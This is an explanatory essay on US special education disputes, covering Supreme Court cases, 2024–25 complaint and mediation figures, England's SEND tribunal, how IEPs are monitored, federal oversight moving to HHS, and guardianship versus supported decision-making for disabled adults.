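While a due process complaint is pending, Daniel generally keeps his three sessions under the stay-put rule. A state complaint alone does not trigger the rule. Stay-put helps whichever side prefers the current plan. If his mother wanted five sessions, the rule would keep him at three until the case ended.

In *Honig v. Doe* (1988), school officials asked the Supreme Court to read an exception for dangerous students into the rule. A San Francisco teenager with emotional disabilities had choked a taunting classmate and kicked out a school window, and the district suspended him indefinitely while it tried to expel him. The Court refused to create the exception because Congress had meant to end schools' power to exclude disabled students on their own authority. A school could still suspend a student for up to ten days and ask a judge for permission to do more.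 Congress has since allowed schools to move a student elsewhere for up to 45 school days in cases involving weapons, drugs or serious injury.

Parents do not have to leave a child in a school that they think is failing him. In *Burlington v. Department of Education of Massachusetts* (1985), the Supreme Court held unanimously that parents who move their child to a private school can recover the tuition if the district's plan was inadequate and the private school was suitable. Parents who lose their case must pay the tuition themselves. Without this rule, even parents who were right would have had to wait years for a decision or pay for a better school with no hope of getting the money back. Endrew's parents relied on the rule when they moved him to a private school.

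The burden of proof can decide a close case. Brian Schaffer's parents wanted their Maryland district to pay for his private school. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the burden belonged to the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents.

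In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the side seeking relief, which is usually the parents. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor acknowledged that schools have an advantage in information and expertise. She thought parents' rights to see school records and obtain an independent evaluation made up for this, and she expected few cases to be evenly balanced. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that a district with a duty to provide an adequate plan should have to show that it has done so. Some states, including New York and New Jersey, have put the burden on districts by law. In most other states, Daniel's mother would have to prove that one session a week is too few, even though the district wants the change.

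A parent would probably need an expert witness to prove her case. A court can order a district to pay the lawyers of parents who win, but the Supreme Court held in *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006) that it cannot order the district to pay their experts. The Murphys had won private school tuition for their son and wanted $29,350 for the educational consultant who helped them. The majority reasoned, much as Rehnquist had in *Rowley*, that Congress must clearly state any condition it attaches to federal money, and IDEA's text does not mention experts' fees. Parents therefore have to pay for their own experts even when they win, while a district can call the psychologists and therapists it already employs.

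Families can also sue for disability discrimination, which a 2025 ruling made easier. Ava, the student in *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools*, had severe epilepsy and so many morning seizures that she could not attend school before noon. Her Minnesota district refused to teach her in the evening, so her school day was much shorter than her classmates'. She won her case under IDEA, then sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act and Section 504, another federal disability law. The lower courts rejected those claims because she had not shown "bad faith or gross misjudgment," a test they applied only to education claims.

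The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the special test. According to AASA, schools now face the same standards under these laws as workplaces, housing and public services. Students who want damages must still prove some form of intent, which most courts define as deliberate indifference. A school's honest mistake about a child's needs would usually not be enough.

### What the 2024–25 figures show

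In October 2026, the federally funded Center for Appropriate Dispute Resolution in Special Education (CADRE) released national figures for the 2024–25 school year. *Special Education Disputes Are Increasing* (Bateman, 2026) summarizes them. Bateman, a former hearing officer, wrote the superintendents' report with two others.

| Procedure | Use in 2024–25 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State complaint | 10,610 filed | 59% of the reports that states issued found a violation |
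| Mediation | 13,197 requested, 7,336 held | 47% of mediations produced an agreement |
| Due process complaint, outside New York | 6.7% more than the year before | About 74% ended without a hearing, and 8.6% were fully decided |

Formal disputes are rare. CADRE's *National & State DR Data Dashboard* shows about 13 state complaints per 10,000 students in special education. But the number of complaints has more than doubled since 2014, and states are having trouble keeping up. They resolved 78 percent of complaints within the 60-day timeline, compared with an average of 92 percent between 2014 and 2022.

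A family may win a state complaint and still not get what the state ordered for their child. *In 'limbo'* (Ruhman, 2026) describes the case of Kelton Lightfoot, a Texas student. The state agency told his district to provide a residential placement, but six months later his family was still waiting while the legal battle continued. Lawyers and advocates fear that his case could weaken the complaint process across the state.

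Families and districts reached agreement in 67 percent of mediations unrelated to a due process complaint, but in only 32 percent of those connected to one. Bateman takes this as a sign that mediation may work better before a dispute becomes a formal case. That is plausible, because parents who have not yet hired a lawyer or accused the school of breaking the law probably find it easier to compromise.

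But the two groups of disputes probably differed from the start. A disagreement over one therapy session is easier to settle than one over $80,000 in private tuition, and less likely to lead to a due process complaint. To measure the effect of timing, researchers would have to offer mediation early to some families and later to others, at random, and compare the results. The 35-point gap is therefore weak evidence of how many hearings earlier mediation would prevent, though mediation is cheap enough to offer early anyway.

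The mix of cases also affects the overall rate, which averaged 66 percent between 2014 and 2019 and is now 47 percent. The 2024–25 figures imply that about 57 percent of mediations were connected to due process complaints. If that share has grown, the overall rate could have fallen even if mediators were as successful as before with each kind of dispute.

It is also hard to tell what happened in the 74 percent of due process complaints that ended without a hearing, which include those that parents withdrew, hearing officers dismissed, or the two sides settled. One mother may have dropped her case because the district gave her everything she wanted, and another because she ran out of money. Most of the remaining complaints that were not fully decided were presumably still pending.

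### Two misleading changes in the totals

Due process complaints outside New York rose by almost 900 in 2024–25. The reported national total fell by 15,496, or 38.6 percent, because New York reported 16,389 fewer. New York had accounted for more than two-thirds of the national total the year before. It then moved a large group of cases out of its hearing system and into a separate unit for "enhanced rate equitable services." These cases mostly involve children in private schools whose parents want the city to pay a provider more than its standard rate.

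The disputes continued after New York stopped counting them as due process complaints. Agudah, an Orthodox Jewish organization, opposes the change because the new unit belongs to the New York City education department's legal office, whose lawyers also represent the city against parents at hearings. It says the unit decides disputes on paper, typically in about 60 days, and that parents who disagree must then use the state complaint process. If this description is right, one of the parties to the dispute now decides it instead of an impartial hearing officer.

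The second change appears in a different survey, the Council for Exceptional Children's *States Report an Increase in Special Education-Related Complaints* (2026), which covered 31 states. Between 2024–25 and 2025–26, the year after CADRE's latest figures, state complaints there rose from 7,907 to 11,523, or 45.7 percent, while mediation requests rose by about 4 percent and hearing requests by about 2 percent. *Special education state complaints jump nearly 50%* (Arundel, August 2026) reported on the increase.

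If schools had suddenly started treating students much worse, hearing requests would probably have risen more. The council reports that many families have lost faith in the U.S. Department of Education, which could lead them to complain to their state instead. Marcie Lipsitt, a Michigan advocate, told K-12 Dive that she had filed about 12 state complaints in six months, more than in the previous 12 years, because the department's civil rights office was "basically closed for business."

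A few busy advocates can noticeably change a state's total number of complaints. Talia Richman (2026), in *Why have special education complaints in Maryland increased 200% since 2022?*, identifies a single advocate in Montgomery County as one possible reason for Maryland's increase. Allen (2026), in *Parents are filing more complaints about special education in CT*, reports that some experts think parents' use of AI may be contributing to the increase in Connecticut. Complaints might therefore increase because more parents know how to file them, even if schools break the law no more often than before.

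### Who uses the system, and who wins

In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, compared school districts in Massachusetts, Michigan, New Jersey, Ohio and Pennsylvania. In general, very high-income districts were more likely than very low-income ones to have at least one formal dispute, and they had more disputes per special education student. In most of these states, predominantly Black or Hispanic districts were less likely to have any disputes than districts with fewer minority students, but their overall dispute rates were generally higher. The study compared districts rather than families, so its data don't show whether the complaints came from the richer parents within each district.

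Cost is a likely reason for the difference by income. Parents and advocates told the auditors that lawyers and experts were expensive, and that some parents did not want to take on a district with more money and knowledge. Conrad (2026) reports that families and districts in Pennsylvania made 900 hearing requests in 2024–25, and that only 112 came from people without a lawyer. AASA says a family's chances of finding a lawyer also depend on where it lives. New York City has thousands of hearings a year, while in Idaho or Mississippi hearings are so rare that a family may have almost no practical access to one.

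Zirkel found that districts win about four out of five court rulings on whether a plan was adequate. In state complaints, 59 percent of the reports found a violation, but the two figures do not measure the same thing. A state may find a violation because a school sent a progress report late, while a judge in one of Zirkel's cases had to decide whether the whole plan was good enough. Parents also choose which procedure to use, and it is much easier to prove that a school missed a therapy session than that it set a plan's goals too low.

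### Why families in England nearly always win

England's counterpart to the IEP is the education, health and care plan, which can cover a person from birth to age 25. Families who disagree with their local authority about a plan can appeal to a national tribunal. Official figures in *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2025) show 25,000 appeals in the 2024–25 school year, 18 percent more than the year before. The tribunal decided about 14,000 appeals, and families won 99 percent of them.

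Families won 99 percent of decided appeals in 2023–24, according to a government answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Special Educational Needs* (2025). A win means that the family won most of the appeal, not necessarily all of it. The 99 percent excludes appeals that families withdrew or authorities conceded before a decision. Families won 66 percent of all appeals that ended that year, but this figure understates their success because it does not count an authority's concession as a win.

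Families do less well in disputes about which school a child should attend. Statisticians analyzed 730 decisions on this question from 2024–25. The tribunal chose the school the parents wanted in 31 percent, and in another 24 percent the authority accepted the parents' choice at the hearing. The tribunal chose the authority's school in 13 percent and neither side's preference in 10 percent. The statisticians could not determine the result in the rest.

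The contrast with American courts is still striking, and the law explains part of it. The English tribunal takes a fresh look at what the child needs, while American judges defer to educators and ask only whether a plan was reasonable. About a quarter of English appeals challenge an authority's refusal to assess a child, and the legal threshold for an assessment is low. Authorities may also have a financial reason to defend weak decisions, because if most families accept a refusal, an authority can save money overall while losing nearly every appeal.

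Families are less likely to appeal decisions they find reasonable, so the 99 percent figure does not mean that almost all of the authorities' decisions are wrong. It does suggest that many families who did not appeal would have won.

According to BERA's *The English SEND tribunal appeal rate*, the government designed its 2014 reforms to make the system less adversarial, but annual appeals rose from 3,147 in 2014–15 to 25,002 a decade later. The tribunal has not kept up. According to EconoTimes' *Guardian Reports Policymakers Weigh New SEND Challenge Routes in England*, it had about 18,000 open cases by the end of June 2026, and in October the justice ministry put the wait for a final hearing at 84 weeks, long enough for a seven-year-old to turn eight or nine.

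More capacity might have prevented much of this backlog. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* (2026) estimates that the special needs tribunal would have needed about 21 percent more capacity to offset the rise since 2021–22, but notes that this may not have been feasible. In August 2026 the tribunal announced a pilot in which some cases would not immediately get a provisional hearing date. In Dyson's *Tribunal tests 'one-touch' to ease SEND backlog* (2026), experts say that streamlining would not solve the main problem, which is too many "indefensible" appeals.

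In February 2026, the government also proposed that the tribunal could cancel an unreasonable choice of school and tell the authority to reconsider, but could no longer choose the school itself. A family could therefore win and the authority could still pick the same school again, with better reasons. Schools would set out most day-to-day support in new individual support plans, and a school panel with an outside specialist would hear unresolved complaints about them.

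The plan is not yet law, and a bill is not expected until early 2027 (Tes, *SEND reform bill unlikely to be published until new year*, 2026). The government has changed since ministers set out the plan (Norden, *What's happening with the SEND reforms?*, 2026). In November the education secretary, Lucy Powell, said officials were still working out how parents could challenge the new support plans. The changes would start in September 2029 at the earliest.

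More than 86,000 people signed Chetwynd's petition, *Protect legal right to support for children with SEND*, which warned that the reforms could weaken families' legal rights and reduce appeals. The government replied in June that the reforms would strengthen schools' legal duties to support children in mainstream settings. Both could be true, since a child could gain a right to more support while the parents lost a way to enforce it.

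### Should something replace hearings?

American superintendents want to change the hearing system too. AASA argues that hearings are slow, hostile and unfair to poorer families, and that they take money and staff time away from teaching. Its 2013 survey put a district's average legal fees at $10,512 per hearing and its average settlement at nearly $24,000. AASA also cites more recent estimates that defense costs $20,000 to $40,000 per case and that settlements often exceed $100,000 in disputes over private tuition. It also cites research in which teachers who took part in hearings were almost twice as likely to consider leaving special education within a year.

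AASA wants states to offer trained facilitators as soon as a disagreement arises. For disputes that continue, it proposes a three-person panel made up of an education expert, a parent or disability-rights representative, and a neutral lawyer. The panel would review the documents within 30 days, bring the two sides together, and issue a decision within 15 days if they still disagreed. Families could leave the process at any time and ask for a hearing, and could appeal the panel's decision in court.

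A panel with varied expertise might understand Daniel's therapy better than a single hearing officer. But it might not be faster, because the proposed limits add up to 45 days, the same as the current deadline, which most cases miss. The report also recommends letting states "replace or supplement" hearings. If a state replaced them, it is unclear what hearing a family could ask for after leaving a panel.

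AASA's second idea deals more directly with uncertainty about what a child needs. An independent consultant would recommend a plan, the school would try it for, say, 45 school days, and the child's progress would help determine what happened next. Daniel's district could try one therapy session a week while his teacher kept the tally, instead of asking a hearing officer to predict the result. But the trial would need to measure more than requests, and his mother would want a say in choosing the consultant, since AASA's suggested candidates include retired administrators.

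Under the association's 2013 version, parents could still sue, but only after following the consultant's plan for a certain time, Sasha Pudelski of AASA told Education Week (2013). Denise Marshall, who directs the Council of Parent Attorneys and Advocates, saw the proposal as an attack on parents. "The fix to inequality is not to do away with due process of law," she said in a report reposted by the Parents' Coalition (2013). S. James Rosenfeld, who ran a training academy for hearing officers, told Education Week that eliminating options was "not a good idea." Advocates argue that the small number of hearings is a sign of success because most families and schools settle their differences without one.

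Both sides agree that hearings favor families with money. Advocates have the better argument about the remedy, because public money for lawyers and experts would more directly help families who cannot afford them. Congress could also reverse the Arlington decision by letting parents who win recover their experts' fees. AASA supports funding for centers that advise parents, but its panels might leave the inequality in place. Families with lawyers could opt out and go to a hearing, while poorer families accepted whatever the panel decided.

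AASA also says there is little evidence that hearings improve students' results. Few studies could detect such an effect, because students whose parents go to a hearing differ from other students in many ways. Hearings may also help children whose parents never file a complaint. If Daniel's district knows his mother can take it before an impartial officer, it has a reason to offer her a second therapy session in January, and no count of hearings would include that offer.

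## How are goals checked and revised, and are they carried out?

Few families file a formal complaint, so a plan's failure is usually discovered in the school's own routine reviews, if at all.

### When a plan has to change

Daniel's mother receives progress reports during the year, and the team must act on what they show by the annual review at the latest. The federal rule in eCFR's *Development, review, and revision of IEP* requires the team to revise the plan "as appropriate" to address any lack of expected progress, the results of a re-evaluation, information from the parents, the child's anticipated needs, or other matters.

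If Daniel is still making three requests a day when the team meets, the team must address that. It must also address what his mother says about his grandmother's picture. The list does not specifically mention a student who reaches his goal early. A team could raise his target under "anticipated needs," but the rule does more to correct goals that are too difficult than goals that are too easy.

After the annual meeting, a parent and the school can agree in writing to change the plan without meeting again. The school must tell the rest of the team about the change, but it has to give the parent a revised copy only if she asks. This makes it easy to move a therapy session from the morning to the afternoon. It also allows a district to email Daniel's mother a form that removes a session, and she might sign it without hearing what his speech therapist thinks. She can refuse to sign and insist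 on a meeting.

The three-year re-evaluation goes deeper than the annual review because it reassesses the child's needs. A parent or teacher can request one sooner, though normally not more than once a year. Agreeing to skip the re-evaluation spares a child with a stable disability pointless testing, but it is a mistake for a child whose goals never fitted him, since the annual review mainly measures him against those goals.

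### Do teachers act on the data?

Collecting data helps students more when teachers must follow rules for responding to it. *Effects of Systematic Formative Evaluation* (Fuchs and Fuchs, 1986) combined 21 controlled studies in which teachers regularly measured students' progress. On average, these students did 0.70 standard deviations better than comparison students. The effect was 0.91 when teachers followed such rules, such as changing their teaching if scores fell below the expected line, and 0.42 when they relied on their own judgment. The studies differed in other ways too, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

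Fuchs, Fuchs and Hamlett (1989) tested one such rule in *Effects of Alternative Goal Structures Within Curriculum-Based Measurement*. They randomly assigned teachers to different ways of monitoring progress in mathematics. One group had to raise a student's goal whenever the student was improving faster than expected, and did so for 15 of 30 students. Teachers who took the same measurements without the rule raised the goal for only one of 30. Students whose teachers had the rule gained about half a standard deviation more on achievement tests.

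In both cases researchers had organized the measuring, so the results don't show how often teachers collect data on their own. Wesson, King and Deno (1984) surveyed special education teachers for *Direct and Frequent Measurement of Student Performance* and found that lack of time was a major reason for not measuring progress often. Vague plans probably make this worse. Few of the goals Cox and colleagues scored made clear who would judge the result, and measuring is easy to skip in a busy week when nobody is assigned to do it.

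### A deaf student on the honor roll

Miguel Luna Perez, who is deaf, attended public school in Sturgis, Michigan, from age nine to twenty. According to his later lawsuit, the district gave him aides who could not sign and who were sometimes absent for hours. Yet he got As and Bs in nearly every class, made the honor roll every semester, and moved up a grade each year. His parents expected him to graduate. A few months before the ceremony, the district told them that he would receive only a certificate of completion because he did not qualify for a diploma.

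He filed a due process complaint, and the district settled before a hearing. It agreed to pay for him to attend the Michigan School for the Deaf and for sign-language lessons for him and his family. The judges who later considered his case had to assume his account was true to decide whether he could sue, so his claims remain allegations.

If these claims are accurate, the ordinary protections did little for him because each depended on someone noticing a problem. His parents could have asked for an independent evaluation, called a meeting or filed a complaint years earlier, but his report cards gave them no reason to. The district that was failing to teach him also graded him and had an obvious interest in good grades. His marks and promotions might have misled even a judge following *Rowley*. A visitor who knew sign language could probably have found out in an afternoon how little he was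 learning.

The federal rule on reviews requires the school to call the team back together if an outside agency, such as a state job-training service, fails to provide a service that the plan promised for the student's move into adult life. The team must then find another way to meet the need. The rule has no matching requirement for services that the school itself fails to provide.

Perez also sued for money under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The lower courts dismissed that claim because families must normally use IDEA's hearing process before suing under another law for something IDEA could provide. In *Perez v. Sturgis Public Schools* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed him to proceed. The Court reasoned that he did not have to finish the hearing process because it could not award him money for past harm. The decision gives districts a financial reason not to mislead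 parents, but it can help a family only after someone discovers the truth, which took more than a decade in Perez's case.

If an AI tutor taught a child, marked her work and wrote the progress reports to her parents, the parents would be in much the same position. They would need someone else to test her now and then, using questions the tutor had not chosen.

### Plans that nobody carries out

Even an accurate tally can mislead a team. Suppose Daniel is stuck at four requests a day in the spring, and his speech therapist missed eleven sessions in the fall. A team that looks only at the tally might decide that the goal of eight was too ambitious and lower it. If the team also checked the therapist's log, it could see that nobody had properly tried the plan. A review therefore needs records of both what the school delivered and what the student did, even if it measures progress on a five-level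 goal attainment scale.

American courts treat an inadequate plan and an undelivered one as separate violations, and they tolerate small lapses in delivery. In *Van Duyn v. Baker School District* (2007), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a school that fails to follow a plan breaks the law only when the failure is "material," meaning more than a minor discrepancy between the services it provided and the ones in the plan. The child does not have to prove that the failure held him back. The rule sensibly allows for occasional absences, such as when a therapist is ill, but it leaves unclear how many missed sessions are too many.

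Chalkbeat's *Thousands of NYC students with disabilities are missing mandated services* (2026) reports, from new city figures, that a growing number of students in New York City, the country's largest school system, are not receiving services in their plans. The city is also taking longer to decide who qualifies. About one in four students had a disability last year, up from one in five a decade ago, and the number classified as autistic rose from 15,000 to 43,873. Officials say they have too few providers while more students need support.

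The city had been doing somewhat better two years earlier. According to its *School-Age Special Education Report September 2024* (2024), 92.4 percent of students were fully receiving their special education programs on June 15, 2024, compared with 90.9 percent a year before. A mid-June figure may overstate how well students were served over the year, since a student whose teacher arrived in March could count as fully served. The overall figure also doesn't show differences between students. The city was fully meeting 94.7 percent of counseling recommendations, but only 82.4 percent when the student needed a bilingual counselor.

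Other gaps follow income and race. The NYC Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, found that schools left 13,800 recommendations for services such as speech therapy and counseling unfulfilled in 2021–22, and that differences between neighborhoods corresponded with racial and income inequalities. Preschoolers fared worse, according to Advocates for Children of New York. Its report *Falling Short* found that 37 percent of preschoolers with disabilities never received at least one type of service they were entitled to that year, and that more than 6,500 who needed speech therapy had no sessions. The group represents families against the city, but its figures come from the city's own data, which it thinks understate the problem.

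Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee that the city will deliver what it owes on time either. The City Reporter's *NYC Misses Legal Deadlines in Most Special-Education Cases, Auditors Find* (2026) reports that independent auditors found the city still misses the legal deadline in the vast majority of cases where a family has already obtained an order for services or payment. This was an improvement on earlier years in the class action, which began in 2003. A child who cannot get to school misses everything else in the plan, and CBS News' *NYC Council grills DOE over lack of school bus service* reports that 467 students with disabilities had no school bus nearly three months into the current school year.

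### Federal checks on the states

Each state is supposed to make sure that its districts follow IDEA, and the federal government checks the states. Every year, states send performance reports to the Office of Special Education Programs, which gives each state one of four ratings, from "meets requirements" to "needs substantial intervention." Since 2014, the ratings have been based on both legal compliance and students' results, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *2026 Determination Letters on State Implementation of IDEA* (2026) and The Advocacy Institute's *How the States Stack Up* (2026).

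Vermont's rating dropped to "needs intervention," the second-lowest, in 2026. The reasons included disabled students' reading and mathematics scores, graduation and dropout rates, long-standing violations, and doubts about whether the state's data were valid, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Vermont assigned status of 'Needs Intervention' in serving children with disabilities* (2026). Checking the data matters because states supply much of the evidence used to rate them, just as Sturgis produced evidence about its own performance when it graded Perez.

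The ratings are a poor guide to whether the country as a whole is improving, because they rely heavily on ranking states against each other. Most states fell short in 2026, but the Advocacy Institute, quoted in Disability Scoop's *Most States Fail To Meet IDEA Requirements, Feds Say* (2026), calls it "mathematically impossible" for all of them to pass. If every state delivered twice as much therapy next year, some would still rank near the bottom.

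### The move to the health department

The federal office that does this checking is part of the Office of Special Education and Rehabilitative Services, which manages about $15 billion in federal funding. On June 16, 2026, the Trump administration announced that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would take over much of the larger office's work. The Department of Justice would take over most civil rights enforcement in schools. Only Congress can close the Education Department, but the department has been transferring its work to other agencies by agreement. It will keep some tasks that the law explicitly assigns to it, according to ABC News' *Trump ramps up Education Department's dismantling with changes on special education* (2026).

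Education Secretary Linda McMahon said the partnership with HHS would strengthen academic outcomes and help disabled people achieve independence and "meaningful employment," as quoted in NPR's *Trump further guts Education Dept. by shifting oversight of special ed* (2026). She also wants to cut federal "micromanagement" while making oversight more effective where it is essential. Officials say students' rights will not change. Kelly Rogers, who then led the special education office, told advocates in July that HHS "is not taking over IDEA. Period," according to NPR's *In private call, Education Dept. tried, but failed, to reassure disability advocates* (2026). But K-12 Dive reports that HHS is to manage IDEA's grant programs, with the Education Department coordinating the fiscal year 2026 grants.

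Critics object to both the new location and the disruption. Chad Rummel, who leads the Council for Exceptional Children, told NPR (2026) that IDEA is "an education law" and that its staff should work alongside the rest of the Education Department instead of in "a medical environment." He fears that the administration wants to strip away federal oversight. The disability organization The Arc argues in *Moving Special Education and Civil Rights Out of Education Department* that the move disregards a federal law placing the monitoring office in the Education Department and will make it harder to hold states accountable. An earlier transfer, which moved career-education funds to the Labor Department's system in 2025, led to major delays for some states, according to Education Week (2026).

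Officials are right that the move does not change IDEA. Daniel would have the same right to three therapy sessions whichever department monitored his state. But monitoring requires staff to read the state's reports, question its data and follow up on violations, and the administration's record on staffing makes its promise of stronger oversight hard to accept. In October 2025 it laid off 121 employees of the special education office, leaving the monitoring office with "no more than a handful of staff," according to Disability Scoop's *As Government Reopens, Ed Department Brings Back Fired Special Education Staffers*. A judge halted the layoffs, and the agreement that ended a government shutdown then required the administration to reverse them.

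*Special education head at Education Department abruptly resigns* (Mehta, 2026) reported that Rogers announced her resignation on September 9, 2026, less than a day before many of her staff were due to move. She had been in the job since May and was supposed to keep supervising them from the Education Department. The transfer reportedly began that week. For *Turmoil in federal special education agency hits at a bad time*, Lord (2026) asked both departments who would now be in charge and had received no answer by September 13. Congress had not approved the reorganization.

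Families are also losing another source of outside help. The Education Department's Office for Civil Rights investigates complaints that a school has discriminated against a disabled student, and parents can file one without paying a lawyer. Layoffs had reduced the office's staff before the announcement. PBS News' *Civil rights enforcement cuts mean fewer staff, closed offices, longer waits* (2026) describes the office as no longer the last resort it once was for parents. Many now file state complaints instead. A state investigator can establish that a district skipped Daniel's therapy, but parents whose complaint is about the state agency itself still need a response from federal officials.

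## Who decides when the student becomes an adult?

While a student is a child, the parents have the right to consent to special education and to take a dispute to a hearing. In most states, these rights will pass from Daniel's mother to Daniel on his eighteenth birthday, whether or not he can use them.

Federal law leaves the choice to the states. Under eCFR's *Transfer of parental rights at age of majority*, a state may transfer all of the parents' IDEA rights to a student who comes of age, unless the student is legally incompetent. Daniel could then read his school records and accept or refuse an evaluation, a service or a new placement. The school would still send notices to his mother. In Texas, she could attend his meetings only if he or the school invited her, according to Partners Resource Network's *Age of Majority* (2024). Maryland generally lets parents keep their rights unless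 they refuse or fail to take part.

The law quoted in Parent Center Hub's *What Does Age of Majority Mean?* requires only that the advance notice in Daniel's IEP state that he "has been informed" of the rights that will transfer. A teacher could read him a list of those rights and truthfully record that she had informed him, even if he understood none of it.

### The options at eighteen

Families can leave the student with full rights or choose among several arrangements, which differ mainly in who decides and how easily the student can end them.

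| Arrangement | Who sets it up | Who decides | How the student can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rights | Nobody needs to | The student | Does not apply |
| Supported decision-making | The student, with chosen supporters | The student, with help | By telling the supporters |
| Power of attorney | The student, by signing a document | The person the student names, on the matters listed | By canceling the document |
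| Educational representative | The school or another body, under state rules | Usually a parent, on school matters only | Under state rules |
| Guardianship | A court | The guardian, on some or all matters | By persuading a court |

A power of attorney would let Daniel's mother keep dealing with the school, but he would have to understand enough to sign one. People may underestimate someone's ability to do this. One family told the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory agency, that a lawyer had ruled out a medical power of attorney because of their son's intellectual disability, although he clearly expressed preferences about his life (*Turning Rights Into Reality*, 2019).

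In some states, an adult student can be found unable to give informed consent to his education program without being declared generally incompetent. Those states must have a way to appoint a parent or another suitable person to represent him. Depending on the state, the appointment may follow a parent's request, a professional's certificate or a finding by the IEP team. This process is quicker and narrower than guardianship, but no judge reviews it. Where the IEP team makes the finding, the school helps decide whether the student keeps the right to challenge its decisions.

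Guardianship affects much more than school. A guardian may decide where a person lives, whom they see and what medical treatment they get, and the person may lose the right to vote or marry. A court can limit a guardian's authority to certain matters, but full guardianship covers personal and financial decisions. It usually lasts until the person dies or a court restores their rights.

Under supported decision-making, Daniel might choose his mother to explain a proposed placement and his former speech therapist to help him express an answer. They could advise him but not consent for him.

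### Do schools steer families toward guardianship?

The National Council on Disability argues that schools push families into guardianship when rights are about to transfer to the student. Staff may ask parents whether they have applied for guardianship before anyone discusses what the student can do or mentions an alternative. A former special education professional told the council that she and her colleagues used to hand parents a "guardianship packet." Others said schools told parents they needed guardianship to keep coming to IEP meetings. That advice is wrong wherever an adult student can invite their parents.

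In survey data from 2015–16, 58 percent of people aged 18 to 22 with intellectual or developmental disabilities who received publicly funded services had guardians. This doesn't show that schools are the reason, since parents also worry about hospitals, banks and benefits offices. A 2015 study that the council cites provides more direct evidence, finding that schools were the most frequent source of referrals to guardianship.

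The council also collected 70 accounts from 19 states and Washington, D.C. People who volunteer accounts are likely to have strong views, and the council did its research with three disability organizations that promote alternatives to guardianship. The accounts are consistent enough to take seriously, and they establish that some schools give families bad advice, but not how many schools do. No national data exist on how many students get guardians right after high school.

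The council's evidence about the consequences of guardianship is weaker. The council reports that people without guardians are more likely to have jobs alongside nondisabled workers. But courts probably appoint guardians more often for people with more extensive disabilities, who would have more trouble finding such jobs with or without a guardian.

Courts could correct bad advice by refusing guardianships that people do not need. Nearly every state calls guardianship a last resort, yet courts overwhelmingly order full guardianship, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Better laws may not be enough to change this. Michigan's law for people with developmental disabilities favors partial guardianships, which expire after five years. But people there told the council that some counties never order them, and one advocate described a "partial" guardianship that left a person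 only the right to choose her own clothes.

### Jenny Hatch chooses her home

Jenny Hatch, a woman with Down syndrome in Newport News, Virginia, worked at a thrift shop and wanted to live with its owners, her friends Kelly Morris and Jim Talbert. Her mother and stepfather asked a court to make them her guardians, with power over where she lived and whom she saw. During the dispute she spent months in group homes that she wanted to leave.

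In August 2013, when she was 29, the judge decided that she did need a guardian but gave weight to her wishes about who it should be. He appointed Morris and Talbert, and she went home with them. Their appointment was for one year, during which they were to help her move to supported decision-making.

The National Council on Disability lists the case among almost 20, up to June 2018, in which courts explicitly chose supported decision-making over guardianship. That description leaves out the year of guardianship, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. The case became famous because it showed that a judge could treat a disabled woman's account of her own life as a reason for a ruling. Hatch could give that account herself, so everyone knew where she wanted to live. They disagreed about whether her wish should settle the matter. For Daniel, the court would first have to find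 out what he wanted.

### Three standards, three answers

Someone who decides for another person can use substituted judgment, which means choosing what that person would have chosen, or best interests, which means choosing what is best for them. The National Guardianship Association, a professional body, puts substituted judgment first and allows best interests only when a guardian cannot discover the person's goals and preferences.

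A third rule comes from the United Nations. Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees disabled people equal recognition before the law. *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' interpretation of that article, rejects best interests as a standard for adults. Instead, if serious efforts to learn what a person wants have failed, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences."

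Suppose Ruth, a retired nurse with advanced dementia, could join a study that involves memory games and monthly spinal taps. The study carries some risk and cannot help her. Years ago, she told her daughter that if she ever got dementia, she would want researchers to learn from her. She now enjoys the games but pulls away when anyone brings out a needle.

Under the best-interests standard, Ruth would stay out of the study. Harrison and Trombetta (2026), in *From Decision Supporter to Informed Surrogate*, argue that risky research with no benefit to the patient cannot be in her clinical interest. The only reason they would accept for enrolling her is a clear earlier wish that fits the particular study. Under substituted judgment, Ruth would probably take part, because she expressed roughly such a wish.

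The best interpretation of Ruth's will has to account for both what she told her daughter and what she does now. Her daughter might reasonably conclude that Ruth still wants to help but does not want the needle, and agree to the games alone. The committee's comment partly supports this answer, since it also recommends that nobody interfere with a person's body without their consent. But it does not explain how to weigh an old wish against a present refusal, and another reader could give the earlier promise more weight.

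Caregivers and clinicians sometimes speak of a "then self" and a "now self" in dementia, as Peterson, Karlawish and Largent (2022) note in *Supported Decision Making with People at the Margins of Autonomy*. Substituted judgment usually favors the then self, while a rule based only on Ruth's behavior today would favor the now self.

### When a person has never stated their values

Ruth's daughter has decades of conversations to draw on. When Daniel turned 18, his mother would have some tallies of his requests, a ranking of his favorite toys and his habit of tapping his grandmother's picture. She could use these to judge what he likes and whom he misses, but not whether he would accept a risky operation to walk more easily, or prefer a group home near his friends to living with her.

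She could ask what Daniel would choose if he were able to weigh such things. But if he had always been able to, he would have had a different childhood and probably different friends and ambitions, so she would be guessing at the wishes of someone who never existed. Nobody could check her guess, because Daniel has never been able to give an answer to compare it with.

Peterson and colleagues see a similar difference in supported decision-making. Families often organize their support around a "life vision," a broad set of goals for the person. Someone who develops Alzheimer's disease probably formed one long ago, so the supporter only has to preserve it. Bigby and colleagues found that relatives of adults with lifelong intellectual disabilities may largely construct the vision themselves. A mother can sincerely say that her son dreams of a quiet life at home when she is the one who wants it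 for him.

Falling back on best interests is more honest in such cases, because the proxy must defend the decision as her own. But a diagnosis alone should not trigger that standard, since many people with developmental disabilities have well-formed values and can state them. When the National Council on Disability compared state laws in 2019, New York told guardians of people with developmental disabilities to use best interests and guardians of other adults to use substituted judgment.

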